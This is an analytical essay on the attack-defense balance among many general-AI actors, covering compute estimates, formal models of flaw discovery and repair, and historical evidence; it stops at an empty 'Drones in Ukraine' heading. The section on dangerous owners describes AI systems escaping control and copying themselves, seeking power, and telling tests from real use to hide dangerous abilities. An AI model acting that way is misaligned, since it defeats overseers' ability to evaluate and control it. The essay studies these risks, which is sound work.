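# Attack and defense in a world where many actors have general AI

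## The question and the premise of cheap general AI

General AI means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a skilled human. If building one becomes cheap, many people will do it, and eventually one of them will build a dangerous system, on purpose or by accident. Researchers on AI risk disagree about what happens then. Some expect the far more numerous well-behaved systems to find and stop the dangerous ones. Others think attack beats defense in at least one important field, such as biology or computer security, so a handful of dangerous systems would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

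Suppose ten thousand groups around the world, including companies, universities, hobbyists and a few criminal gangs, can each train a general AI. Of their systems, 9,990 are aligned, meaning they reliably do what their operators intend and pursue no harmful goals of their own, and their operators want nothing terrible. What can these 9,990 do about the other ten, which are dangerous?

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing them by hand. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the system does well on examples or practice tasks. This uses computing power, or compute, which researchers measure by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation on two numbers. Computing speed is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). Running a finished system once takes a tiny fraction of the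 compute used to train it. Some developers publish the weights, and anyone can then download such an open-weight model, run it and modify it, including the parts that make it refuse harmful requests.

### Attack and defense as a ratio of costs

In 1998, the political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the offense-defense balance in wars between states as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the defender's forces. A ratio above one means attacking costs more than defending. The definition also works for other kinds of conflict if "take territory" is replaced with "succeed".

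Suppose each of the ten thousand groups has $1 million and the ratio is 3, meaning that breaking into a target costs three times what its defenders spent on it. The aligned groups have $9.99 billion in total and the ten hostile ones have $10 million. If there is only one target, the attackers need about $30 billion and have no chance. But if there are ten thousand separate targets, such as hospitals, and the defenders spread their money evenly, each gets $999,000 of protection. A break-in then costs about $3 million, so the hostile groups can pay for three, even though the ratio favors defense. Barten and Martin, in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, call this the "many-to-one" problem, in which the defender has to secure many weak points and the attacker needs only one success.

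How thinly defenders must spread their resources depends on the field. A programmer who repairs a flaw in widely used software repairs it for everyone who installs the update, so one repair can protect millions of machines. However, many owners install updates late or never, and an attacker who finds the flaw first also has to do the work only once. Biology has no equivalent of a software update, because somebody has to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to people one at a time, while a contagious pathogen spreads without further work by whoever released it. Barten and Martin rate biology as strongly offense-dominant at present, in ratings they call speculative. In physical conflict, drones and robots require factories, fuel and time, and governments already own most of the heavy weapons. Intelligence speeds up those physical steps less than it speeds up writing an attack program.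 A good result for defenders in one field is therefore weak evidence about other fields, and it does not make up for a bad result elsewhere, because the attacker chooses the field.

### Could general AI become cheap?

The discussion so far assumes that thousands of groups can train general AI, but the trend at the top of the industry is toward models that fewer groups can train. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the field, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known training run it lists is that of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. These figures are rough. Epoch AI's *Models Over 1e25 FLOP* labels several of its estimates "low-precision" or "speculative", and its range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Even so, very few companies can pay for training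 on this scale.

Small actors might still get general AI by waiting for a developer to publish the weights of a capable enough model. The lag is the length of that wait. The stronger form of the premise is that small actors could train general AI themselves from scratch, and the main evidence for this is the human brain.

For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimation. He relies most on the method based on the brain's mechanisms. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and signals cross each one an average of 0.1 to 1 times per second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 crossings per second. If imitating each crossing takes 1 to 100 floating-point operations, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second (FLOP/s). Carlsmith thinks it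 more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. Both judgments assume the right software, which he warns may be very hard to create.

Carlsmith's figures are only speeds for running a brain's worth of computation. People who use them to argue about training treat growing up as the training run and multiply the speed by its length in seconds. A billion seconds is a little under 32 years, which is longer than it takes to reach adulthood, but none of these estimates is accurate to within a factor of two.

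10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP

Carlsmith's full range gives 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. The estimate for Grok 4 is 500 times the central value and five times the top of the range.

One obvious objection is that the calculation leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, so a newborn does not start from nothing. A second objection seems more serious because it comes from experience. Developers have already used this much compute many times. Epoch AI's *Tracking Large Scale AI Models* counted 11 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and 81 by 2024. Almost half of the 81 had downloadable weights, and most of those used between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. None of the 81 was a general AI. If a brain's worth of compute is enough to train one, doing so also requires a method that those developers did not have.

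### Byrnes's argument for a cheap method

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks the method exists and can be found. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, get nearly all their power from imitating human text and will never become general AI, however much their makers add to them. He expects general AI to come from a different kind of learning algorithm. His evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which consists of about 100 million repeating units. He regards it as more or less one uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. This is also his answer to the complaint about evolution. The human genome is small, so whatever evolution put into the design has to be simple enough to fit in it, and humans went on to invent farming, computers and rockets with that one design, unmodified.

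His estimates are at the low end. In an earlier post, *Thoughts on Hardware Compute Requirements for AGI*, he calls 10^14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound, which is about the speed of one high-end gaming graphics card (8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s). In *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that one such card would be enough for training as well as running, and that training would take a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. His benchmark for that year is GPT-4, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a thousandth is 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

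The two guesses are hard to reconcile, because at its rated speed the card would need more than seven years to perform 2 × 10^22 operations. Byrnes says in a footnote that training on one card might take many months, but that he actually expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, data-center chips that each perform on the order of 10^15 operations per second. Ten of them would finish in a little over three weeks, close to the "couple weeks" he has in mind. The difference hardly matters here, because a small company could afford ten H100s and, as Byrnes points out, they would be nearly impossible to track. He concludes that once the method is known, tens of thousands of actors will probably be able to train a superintelligence (an AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work).

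The price is plausible even for readers who reject his lower figures. A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* estimates that 3 × 10^23 FLOP costs roughly $200,000 and expects that to fall to about $30,000 within five years. At the $200,000 rate, the central brain estimate of 10^24 FLOP costs less than $700,000.

The main reason for doubt, as Byrnes agrees, is that nobody knows such an algorithm. Neuroscientists have dozens of contradictory theories of what the layers of the cortex do, and the simulations built on them are toy models. Byrnes compares the search to that for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics that might have a short solution nobody has found. He guesses that the new method will arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", but doesn't put much weight on this estimate. He argues that a cheap design is possible, but gives very little reason to expect one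 by any particular date. One commenter concludes that anyone who thinks language models will stall should find the next decade reassuring, because neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm.

Other objections are more technical. One commenter notes that several recent language model designs perform about as well as the transformer, the standard design, without clearly beating it, which suggests that progress comes more from scale than from clever algorithms. Another replies that all these designs may share a limit that a very different approach would not have. Under the hardware post, a critic objects that brain signals are sparse, with most connections silent at any moment, and that graphics cards run such circuits very differently from nerve tissue, so a card's rated speed may be a poor guide to how well it would run a brain-like system.

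The objection that matters most for the scenario concerns the order of events. A long reply to Byrnes argues that an inefficient version of any new method will come before the efficient one, and will first work on very large clusters of chips. Its writer expects somebody with far more hardware to train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anybody can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. If so, large developers would have general AI for some time before small actors did, and could use that time to build defenses. Byrnes expects no such interval. He also doesn't expect ten thousand rival systems in rough balance, because he thinks the first superintelligence could crush or buy out all competition, a view close to the claim that only a monopoly on the technology can prevent disaster. His essay therefore supports the premise that general AI will be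 cheap, but counts against the premise that many actors will have it. For thousands of groups to have general AI at once, the method has to be cheap, and progress has to be slow enough that nobody wins outright before the rest catch up. That is a conjecture, though the brain makes it hard to rule out.

### Three kinds of dangerous owner

The ten dangerous systems in the scenario may be dangerous in different ways. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts, separates malicious use from malfunctions. Barten and Martin also distinguish owners who would welcome help in stopping their AI from owners who would resist it.

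The first case is an owner who wants to do harm, such as a group trying to start an epidemic. Its AI may obey it perfectly. Alignment research doesn't help against such a group and might even give it a more dependable tool. It helps to make targets harder to attack, screen laboratories' orders for synthetic DNA, and find the people involved, who can be deterred by the threat of punishment like anyone else.

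A careless owner poses a different problem. He wanted a useful assistant but got a system that pursues its own goal, escapes his control and perhaps copies itself onto other people's machines. The threat of prison won't deter the escaped system, although it may make other owners more careful beforehand. The owner will often let defenders shut the system down if he accepts that something is wrong, but Barten and Martin point out that he may not see his AI as a threat. Testing before release should catch some of these systems, but Bengio and colleagues report that it has become less reliable because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed.

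Other owners want their AI to take power. They may believe that it would govern better than people do, or that a rival's AI will take over if theirs does not. Such a system also does what its owner intends, and it might act legally for a long time, for example by buying companies, winning arguments and making officials depend on it. Barten and Martin argue that defenders who obey the law could step in only after the system had broken it. Better detection would not solve this, since the owner may be open about the plan, and somebody would still need the authority to stop the system.

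### Why the evidence is indirect

No world with thousands of general AI systems has existed, and Barten and Martin concede that much of the thinking about AI takeover rests on extrapolation, analogy and thought experiments. Formal models give exact results, but those results depend on assumptions that the modelers chose. The history of weapons and computer crime covers human attackers against human defenders. Measurements of how far the large developers lead apply to present methods, and a discovery of the kind Byrnes expects would make them obsolete. In controlled tests, an AI model usually attacks a target set up for the test, often with nobody defending it, while field data and investigations of real attacks cover only the attacks that someone noticed. Legal and strategic reasoning can show that a plan is unlawful or contradicts itself, but it can't predict how a lawful and consistent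 plan would turn out. Governments also face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

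## Formal models of attack and defense

In the example of the ten thousand groups, a ratio of 3 meant that a break-in cost three times what the defenders spent, whether they spent a thousand dollars or a billion. In real conflicts, the ratio may change with the amount spent. General AI would let both sides do far more with the same money, so it matters how the balance changes as they both become more capable. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied this with two small mathematical models, one of an invading army and one of hackers looking for flaws in software.

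Both models use a contest success function, a tool that economists sometimes apply to competition and conflict. It takes the attacker's investment A and the defender's investment D and gives the success that the attacker can expect:

expected success = F(A, D)

Success can be the area of land taken, the number of systems broken into, or 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Investments can be in dollars, soldiers or hours of work. Once F is known, we can describe the balance by fixing the level of success and asking how much the attacker must invest to reach it, or by fixing the ratio of investments, for example at one to one, and asking how well the attacker does. Either answer may change as D grows. A wall along half a border does little good if the enemy can walk around it, so a defender who doubles the spending and closes the gap gets much more than twice the protection. France's Maginot Line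 did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 the German army came through Belgium.

### More soldiers on both sides

In the invasion model, the defender has to hold a front with N points where the invader might attack. The defender can't tell which points the invader will choose, so its best plan is to spread its army evenly. The invader concentrates its troops at as few points as possible, up to a maximum density M, beyond which soldiers get in each other's way and become an easy target for artillery. Because defenders fight from cover, the invader loses B soldiers for every defender at each point it attacks. Any invaders left there break through.

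Garfinkel and Dafoe draw their graphs for ten points, where each unit of defense stops two units of attack (B = 2) and the invader can send at most 1 unit to any point (M = 1). If both armies have size 1, the defender has 0.1 at each point. The invader sends everything to one point, loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 through. If both have size 2, the invader attacks two points, loses 0.4 at each and gets 1.2 through in total. The total is also 1.2 at size 3, and it falls to 0.8 at size 4. At size 5 nothing gets through, because the defender has 0.5 at every point, which is enough to stop the 1 unit the invader can send there.

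So growth on both sides helps the invader at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this OD-scaling, for "offensive-then-defensive". Their model leaves out reinforcements and differences in terrain, but they report that a much more complicated model of ground combat, with several dozen parameters, makes the same prediction.

### More searching for software flaws

The second model concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that attackers can exploit before the maker has published a fix. A program contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, both at random. A flaw that the defender has also found is worthless to the attacker, so the attacker keeps only the share of its finds that the defender missed:

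expected zero-days = A × (N − D) / N

With ten flaws in the program, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days if both sides find one flaw, 2.5 if both find five, 0.9 if both find nine, and none if both find all ten. The attacker keeps almost all of its finds when both sides search little, because they rarely find the same flaw, but loses most of them when both search a lot, because the defender has found nearly every flaw too. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that attackers seldom rediscover the flaws that defenders find, so defensive searching hardly reduces the attackers' supply. In this model, his argument holds as long as both sides search little.

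An average of 0.9 zero-days doesn't say how often the attacker has at least one, and for a catastrophe one may be enough. A simplified version of the model, offered here only as an illustration, gives that probability directly. A program has 10 flaws, and each side finds each flaw independently with probability p. The attacker wins if it finds at least one flaw that the defender missed. For a single flaw the chance of this is p(1 − p), so for all ten it is

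P = 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Average number of flaws only the attacker has | Chance that the attacker wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 9% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 94% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 9% |

Defenders do badly across a wide range in the middle of the table. If AI raised the skill of both sides from 1% to 50%, a program that was fairly safe would almost certainly be compromised, even though both sides had improved equally. Defenders would need to reach about 99% to make the program as safe as it was before.

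Garfinkel and Dafoe trace the pattern to a few conditions that the invasion and the software search share. An attack fails wherever the defender has full coverage, and with enough spending the defender can achieve this everywhere. At lower spending, the attacker can find places where it is far ahead of the defender. The attack as a whole achieves something as long as it succeeds in at least one place.

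Missile defense probably doesn't meet the condition about full coverage. Suppose each interceptor has a 50% chance of destroying its target and the defender fires two at every incoming missile. On average, a quarter of the missiles get through, which is 2.5 out of 10 or 250 out of 1,000. As both sides spend more, more missiles get through, unless the defender can fill the sky with so many interceptors that no path is open. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it could do so without the interceptors hitting each other. They think drones might be able to block every path, since drones can hover and coordinate. They leave attacks with pathogens to future work, so OD-scaling is not a forecast for biology.

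### What the late advantage of defense depends on

The last row of the table is the one that gives reason for hope about a world where many actors have general AI, but it depends on assumptions that may not hold.

The share of flaws the defender finds can matter more than whether the two sides invest equally. Suppose a system has ten flaws, the defender has an independent 99% chance of finding each one, and an attacker with unlimited resources finds them all. The attacker wins if the defender misses at least one, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99^10, or just under 10%. If the defender's chance of finding each flaw is only 90%, the same attacker wins 65% of the time. A defender that finds nearly all flaws is therefore unlikely to lose to a richer attacker, while one that finds only half can outspend the attacker and still lose most of the time.

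The illustration also assumes that the two sides' findings are independent. Two copies of the same AI model will probably look for flaws in the same places, though, while two people searching by hand may look in quite different ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that more overlap favors the defender. Suppose that both sides get the same result for 90% of the flaws and search independently for the rest. At p = 50%, the attacker's chance falls from 94% to 22%. If attackers and defenders use the same few open-weight models, overlap could make the middle of the table much less dangerous. It would help less against a group that trained its own system by a different method.

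A third assumption is that the stock of flaws is fixed, but programmers add code all the time, and new code has new flaws. If the maker ships a new version every month with ten new flaws, and each side finds 99% of them, the attacker has a 9% chance each month of finding one the defender missed, and a 70% chance over a year. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept this limit and expect a decisive advantage for defense only if defenders can find large majorities of their flaws faster than new ones appear. AI could raise or lower the number of new flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites an analysis by Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to produce "a larger number of more complex products to defend" but also thinks it may help people design software with fewer flaws.

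Program size has a similar effect. With 1,000 flaws instead of ten, an attacker facing a defender who finds 99% of them is practically certain to win. Both sides would have to find 99.99% to bring the attacker's chance back to around 9%. If the program is enormous and effort stays the same, the fraction (N − D)/N in Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula approaches 1, which means that the attacker keeps nearly every flaw it finds and the defender's work makes almost no difference. The late advantage still exists in theory, but reaching it would take more effort than anyone can invest.

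### When repairs take time

In both of Garfinkel and Dafoe's models, each side makes all its investments at once, in a single round. They suspected that adding more rounds would not usually change the pattern, but had not explored this in depth. Two groups of engineers have since built models in which new flaws keep appearing and repairs take time, and their results are less favorable to defense.

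Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) model open flaws as a queue in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*. New flaws join the queue, and each leaves when a defender repairs it or an attacker exploits it, whichever happens first. They then let AI speed up arrival, exploitation and repair by the same factor. If everything runs three times as fast and attackers exploit the same share of flaws, there are three times as many successful attacks per year, even though neither side has gained on the other. Yun and colleagues find that the increase can be more than proportional. Their model allows for a feedback in which a longer queue forces defenders to divide a limited repair capacity among more flaws and gives attackers more targets.

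They also found a partial remedy. Using records of real flaws in open-source software, a few of which take extremely long to repair, they simulated a defender whose learning algorithm adjusts the pace of repair over time. The average number of unrepaired flaws fell by more than 90% with no increase in the overall budget. The simulation suggests that some of the trouble comes from how defenders use their capacity.

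Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, add the fact that attackers attract other attackers. While a flaw is open, each active attacker draws in new ones at rate λ, and leaves after exploiting the flaw, which happens at rate θ. The crowd therefore grows at rate λ − θ. Defenders discover flaws at rate δ and repair them at rate μ, while new flaws appear at rate γ, so their spare repair capacity is μ − γ. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if

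λ − θ < δ  and  λ − θ < μ − γ

The average number of attacks per flaw can be infinite, even though each flaw suffers only finitely many, because rare flaws that stay open for a very long time attract so many attacks. The two conditions mean that discovery and repair are separate bottlenecks. A defender whose AI is already very good at finding flaws gains little from improving it further if the repair team can't keep up. For a fixed total budget, Cosandal and colleagues prove that the best split makes the discovery rate equal to the spare repair capacity.

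In the paper's numerical example, the capabilities of both sides rise by the same factor, and attackers overtake the defenders' discovery of flaws. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose λ = 2, θ = 1 and δ = 1.5 per week, with plenty of repair capacity. The crowd grows at rate λ − θ = 1, below 1.5, so the defender is safe. If AI triples both λ and δ, the crowd grows at rate 6 − 1 = 5, while discovery reaches only 4.5. If AI also triples θ, the growth rate is 6 − 3 = 3 and the defender stays safe. The danger therefore depends on which steps AI speeds up, which the model doesn't determine. In a second version, attackers gradually lose interest in an old flaw, and the average stays finite whatever the rates are.

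### Why there is no single balance

All these models describe a single conflict over one objective, with the attacker and defender fixed in advance. An essay from The Course Correct, *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance*, argues that people are wrong to forget this and speak as if a technology had a single balance. It uses three invented countries and writes each balance as the attacker's cost to the defender's, so 3:1 favors defense.

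Even two countries that share one border have several balances between attack and defense, depending on which country attacks and how much territory it wants. If the fictional Countryland wants half of mountainous Nationplace, attacking costs three times as much as defending, a ratio of 3:1. If it wants the whole country, the ratio might be only 1:1, because Nationplace has too few people to defend all its territory. If Nationplace attacks Countryland, the ratio might be 1:6, because Countryland is flat and Nationplace has built its army for attack. Countryland also faces a different ratio against a third country, Stateground, whose exposed coasts make it 1:2.

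When either side might strike first, the essay multiplies the two ratios into a "compound" balance:

3:1 × 1:6 = 3:6 = 1:2

For each unit that Nationplace spends, Countryland must spend 3 to attack successfully but 6 to defend itself. Defending is twice as hard for Countryland as attacking, so it has a reason to strike first. Nationplace has the same reason, because its advantage is larger in attack than in defense. The 3:1 ratio alone would make the situation look safe. This reasoning assumes that the opponent spends about the same amount whether it attacks or defends, which the essay doesn't discuss.

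Countryland could respond with border fortifications that raise the second ratio from 1:6 to 1:1. The compound balance becomes 3:1, and neither neighbor wants to attack the other. But in the story, Stateground secretly has contagious biological weapons, which it has never used for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. The fortifications remove that fear, so the compound balance between Countryland and Stateground drops to 1:50. The essay takes the geometric mean of 3:1 and 1:50, about 1:4, as a rough balance for the whole system. It draws a lesson from this for programs that promote defensive technology, but says that nobody knows the right way to combine the ratios.

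The geometric mean looks like a poor choice for catastrophic risks. Nine conflicts at 3:1 and one at 1:50 have a geometric mean of about 1.8:1, which favors defense, although the tenth conflict could kill everyone. If one loss is enough to cause a catastrophe, the worst ratio is more informative than any average.

### When a strong offense leaves states better off

So far it has gone without saying that an advantage for defense is good and an advantage for offense is bad. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, argue that this is only partly true for states. In their model, two identical states repeatedly decide how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. Arms produce nothing that anyone can consume, so they only reduce welfare. If there is a war, the loser disappears, and the winner takes everything and never needs arms again. An attacker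 with arms a fights a defender with arms d and wins with probability

m × a / (m × a + d)

where m measures the advantage of offense. With equal arms, the attacker wins 25% of the time if m = 1/3, half the time if m = 1, and 75% of the time if m = 3.

If m is very small, attacking is hopeless, a few weapons are enough to deter it, and both states do well. As m rises, each must spend more on arms to deter the other, until no amount of arms can deter an attack and war follows. Past m = 1, though, further increases make both states better off. They spend less on arms, because a larger army matters less when the outcome depends mostly on who strikes first. Wars also get shorter. In the last version of the model, a war consists of separate operations, each of which ends in stalemate with probability 1/(m + 1). A war takes eleven operations on average when defense has a tenfold advantage, and 1.1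 when offense does. Welfare is therefore highest when defense is very strong, lowest in the middle, and somewhat higher again when offense is very strong.

Bressler and colleagues illustrate the middle and the right side of the U with Napoleon. He invaded Austria in 1805 with 210,000 men and held Vienna in just over two months. For Russia in 1812, where distance and poor farmland favored the defenders, he assembled 685,000 men and lost most of them. Bressler and colleagues warn against taking their result as an argument for strong offense, because strong defense is still best in the model, a voluntary union of states would bring the benefits of conquest without the war, and leaders have often started wars that they wrongly expected to be short. As an exception to the U, if war is so destructive that even a certain victory isn't worthwhile, neither state attacks, however strong offense is.

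### Thousands of attackers, one success

The late advantage of defense in the software models holds up well even when there are many attackers. Suppose the defender has a 90% chance of finding each of the ten flaws, and each attacker has a 10% chance. One attacker has about a 10% chance of finding something the defender missed. With ten attackers working independently, the chance that at least one of them does is 49%, and with a hundred it is 65%. It is still 65% with a thousand, because the attackers together find virtually every flaw and the result depends only on whether the defender missed one. If the defender has a 99% chance of finding each flaw, the attackers' chance stays below 10% however many there are.

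A large majority of aligned systems can help the defenders even more if they pool their work, but it is close to useless if they don't. In the earlier example of 9,990 aligned groups and ten hostile ones, suppose that each group's AI has only a 0.1% chance of finding any given flaw in a program with ten flaws. If the aligned groups all search the same program, share what they find and repair it at once, the chance that the hostile groups hold a flaw that everyone else missed is about 1 in 220,000. But if there are ten thousand different programs of this kind, and each aligned group searches only its own while the hostile groups search them all, the hostile groups break into about 950 of them.

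This calculation also assumes that the 9,990 systems search independently. Overlap among the defenders' searches hurts them, unlike overlap with the attackers' searches. If the aligned systems are all copies of one model and find the same flaws, 9,990 searches find no more than one would, and ten hostile systems trained in other ways would have nearly a 10% chance even against the shared program. Repairs also take time, and all the attackers can exploit a flaw between its discovery and its repair, so the results on slow repair probably become more serious as attackers multiply.

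If defense works like interceptors, with each attack having its own chance of slipping through, the probability that at least one succeeds approaches certainty as the number of attacks grows. A defense that stops 99.9% of attempts has a 63% chance of failing at least once against 1,000 independent attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out that someone attacking a computer system usually has to take several steps, and defenders may notice each of them. If there are five steps and a 20% chance of detection at each, about a third of attackers get through unseen. That helps a lot against three attackers, but about a thousand out of three thousand would still get through unless defenders learn from the ones they catch and close the path for the rest.

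The compound balance remains useful, because defenders who expect to lose to a hostile system have a reason to attack it before it is ready. But ten thousand groups form about 50 million pairs, and each pair has one ratio in each direction for every objective, which is more than anyone could estimate.

The right side of the U in Bressler, Trager and Dafoe's model applies least well to a world where many actors have general AI. On that side, states gain from a strong offense because a quick war leaves one winner and no further need for arms. But if anyone with a few chips can train a general AI, defeating one opponent doesn't stop the next from appearing, so the destruction would recur without the lasting peace that makes up for it in the model. The exception for wars too destructive to be worth winning offers little protection either, because it assumes that an attacker wants to avoid the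 destruction, and a group that wants an epidemic does not.

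## The historical record of attack and defense

In the formal models, the balance between attack and defense can swing widely as both sides become more capable. The essayist Maxwell Tabarrok looked for such swings in the past and found very few. His main evidence is a graph of the share of the world's population that died in war each year from 1400 to 2013. The share fluctuates a lot but has almost no long-run trend. It was similar in 1640, when people fought with swords and horses, and in 1940, when they fought with tanks and aircraft. According to Tabarrok, no later technology pushed the rate far outside its range between 1400 and 1650.

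He finds the same stability in two other fields. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, which gave criminals far more power, but viruses and ransomware still endanger only a small part of the internet's economic value. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold, but biological attacks, such as the 2001 anthrax letters, have not become noticeably more frequent or harmful.

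Tabarrok's first explanation is that every attacker also has something to defend. An invader must hold the land it takes, and a hacker must keep others out of his own computers, so a technology that makes attacks easier doesn't clearly favor anyone. His second is that defenders will spend up to the value of what they could lose. If $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would buy any countermeasure that cost less than $10 billion, so the loss of the carrier is only an upper limit on the harm. He compares people who fear a great shift toward attack with those who expected the economy to collapse as oil ran out, who projected the rising price of oil but not the substitutes that buyers would switch to. Tabarrok concludes that anyone who expects AI to upset the balance has to explain why it would differ from all earlier technologies.

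### What the examples leave out

The graph of war deaths has a logarithmic scale, on which each step up is a tenfold increase, so large changes look small. The rate mostly moves between about 1 and 100 deaths per 100,000 people a year. For a population of 8 billion, that range is 80,000 to 8 million deaths a year. If pandemic deaths rose a hundredfold for a decade and then fell back, the same kind of graph would also show no long-run trend.

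Deaths are also a poor measure of how hard it is to attack. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, a reply to Tabarrok, points out that a worldwide death rate can't show the balance between any two opponents, and that strong defenses can make wars longer and bloodier. Defense had a great advantage in the First World War, when the death rate reached one of its peaks. The reply proposes changes in territory as a better measure. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30% of the world's land, while the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago almost certainly controlled less than 1%. Some of this growth came from settlement and better administration, but it still suggests that attackers and defenders haven't always been evenly matched.

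The computer-security example is partly circular, because people only put things on the internet if they can mostly defend them. In the Second World War, teams of experts could break German Enigma codes. Today anyone can download encryption that, as far as anyone knows, no government can break, and online shopping and banking depend on it. This was a large shift toward defense, but it doesn't show up in the share of online wealth that criminals steal. Without such encryption, the internet would be much smaller, and criminals might steal about the same share of the wealth on it. A shift toward attack could be hidden in the same way, if people stopped building things they couldn't protect.

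In biology, sequencing had been affordable for a small group for only about eight years when Tabarrok wrote. Earlier price drops made no difference to such a group because sequencing was still too expensive. Sequencing also only reads DNA, and an attacker would have to produce a pathogen as well.

Tabarrok could still maintain that the balance returns to normal in the end, but a temporary advantage can do lasting harm. Many societies no longer exist because a stronger neighbor conquered or exterminated them before others had the same weapons. A brief advantage may even encourage its holder to attack before others catch up. Tabarrok's economic mechanism also takes time. One of his examples is the protection of American presidents, whom the Secret Service put behind armor and bulletproof glass once accurate rifles had become common. But the government added armor and a fixed roof to the presidential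 car only after a rifleman had killed John F. Kennedy in it.

His other mechanism might not apply to AI at all. A system that no longer needed human workers could make the air unbreathable without much danger to itself, to use the reply's crude example. It could also keep its weapons secret or build ones that people can't operate. A commenter on the reply adds that human victors have nearly always wanted to live in the place they conquered, which limited the damage they were willing to do, but this is less reassuring when the attacker is a machine.

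The reply also reads the graph as evidence that the worst wars are becoming deadlier. No conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000, but several in each century since have. Another commenter suggests that wars have come to involve more countries at once without becoming more destructive for the countries in them. The English Civil War killed around 4.5% of the population but hardly affected the world's death rate, because it involved one country. By 1914, many countries were fighting at the same time. Even the Second World War killed only a few percent of humanity. But nobody would survive to record human extinction, so its absence from the record is weak evidence that it can't happen.

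### Measuring how easy conquest was

Political scientists have tried to judge the balance more directly. Van Evera (1998) argues in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* that war is much more likely when conquest is easy. Because conquest is almost never easier than defense, he counts a period as favoring offense if conquest was easier than usual.

He gives ten reasons for the link. For example, easy conquest tempts ambitious states to attack, and it drives even peaceful ones to seek more land because their borders don't protect them. It also makes governments more secretive, so they misjudge each other's strength, and it makes surprise attacks more rewarding. Suppose a surprise attack turns a two-to-one disadvantage into a two-to-one advantage. That can decide the war if an invader needs only one and a half times the defender's forces, but it changes little if the invader needs three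 times as many.

Van Evera rated how far weapons and military methods favored attack in eight periods of European history. He then factored in diplomacy, such as whether other states would come to a victim's aid. He also rated how far leaders at the time believed attack was favored.

| Period | Military factors favored | Military and diplomatic factors together favored | Leaders believed they favored | War among great powers |
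|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Defense | Neither | Neither | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Attack | Attack | Attack | High |
| 1816–56 | Defense | Defense | Defense | Low |
| 1856–71 | Neither | Attack | Attack | Medium |
| 1871–90 | Defense | Defense | Defense | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defense | Defense | Attack | High |
| 1919–45 | Attack | Attack | Attack | High |
| 1945–1990s | Defense | Defense | Defense | Low |

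The amount of war follows leaders' beliefs about how easy conquest is more closely than how easy it actually is. The two differed greatly from 1890 to 1918, when machine guns, barbed wire, trenches and railroads had made conquest extremely difficult, but leaders thought it was easy and went to war.

Statecraft also mattered a great deal, and Van Evera himself calls technology "only one part of the picture." Between 1856 and 1871, weapons favored neither attack nor defense, but Britain had withdrawn into isolation and Russia had lost interest in keeping the peace to its west. Prussia could therefore fight Denmark, Austria and France one after another without outside interference. After 1871, Bismarck built a network of defensive alliances and Britain became active again. Weapons had hardly changed between 1870 and 1875, when Britain and Russia deterred a new German attack on France by warning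 that they would not allow it.

However, Van Evera describes these ratings as his own estimates, based on historians' accounts. He knew which periods had been violent when he judged how easy conquest had been, so the ratings are not independent measurements. Eight periods is also a very small sample. James Fearon, another political scientist, objected that easy conquest should make states more cautious, because they could lose everything in a war. Van Evera considers this logically sound but finds that very few leaders have reasoned that way.

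Van Evera's treatment of nuclear weapons shows why his results are hard to apply to catastrophic risks. He thinks that thermonuclear weapons gave defense an overwhelming advantage after 1945, which makes sense if the aim is conquest, since nobody can expect to take over a country that would respond with nuclear weapons. But the same weapons made it far easier to destroy a country. A defensive advantage in his sense offers no protection against an attacker who wants only destruction and has no territory to retaliate against.

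### Drones in Ukraine

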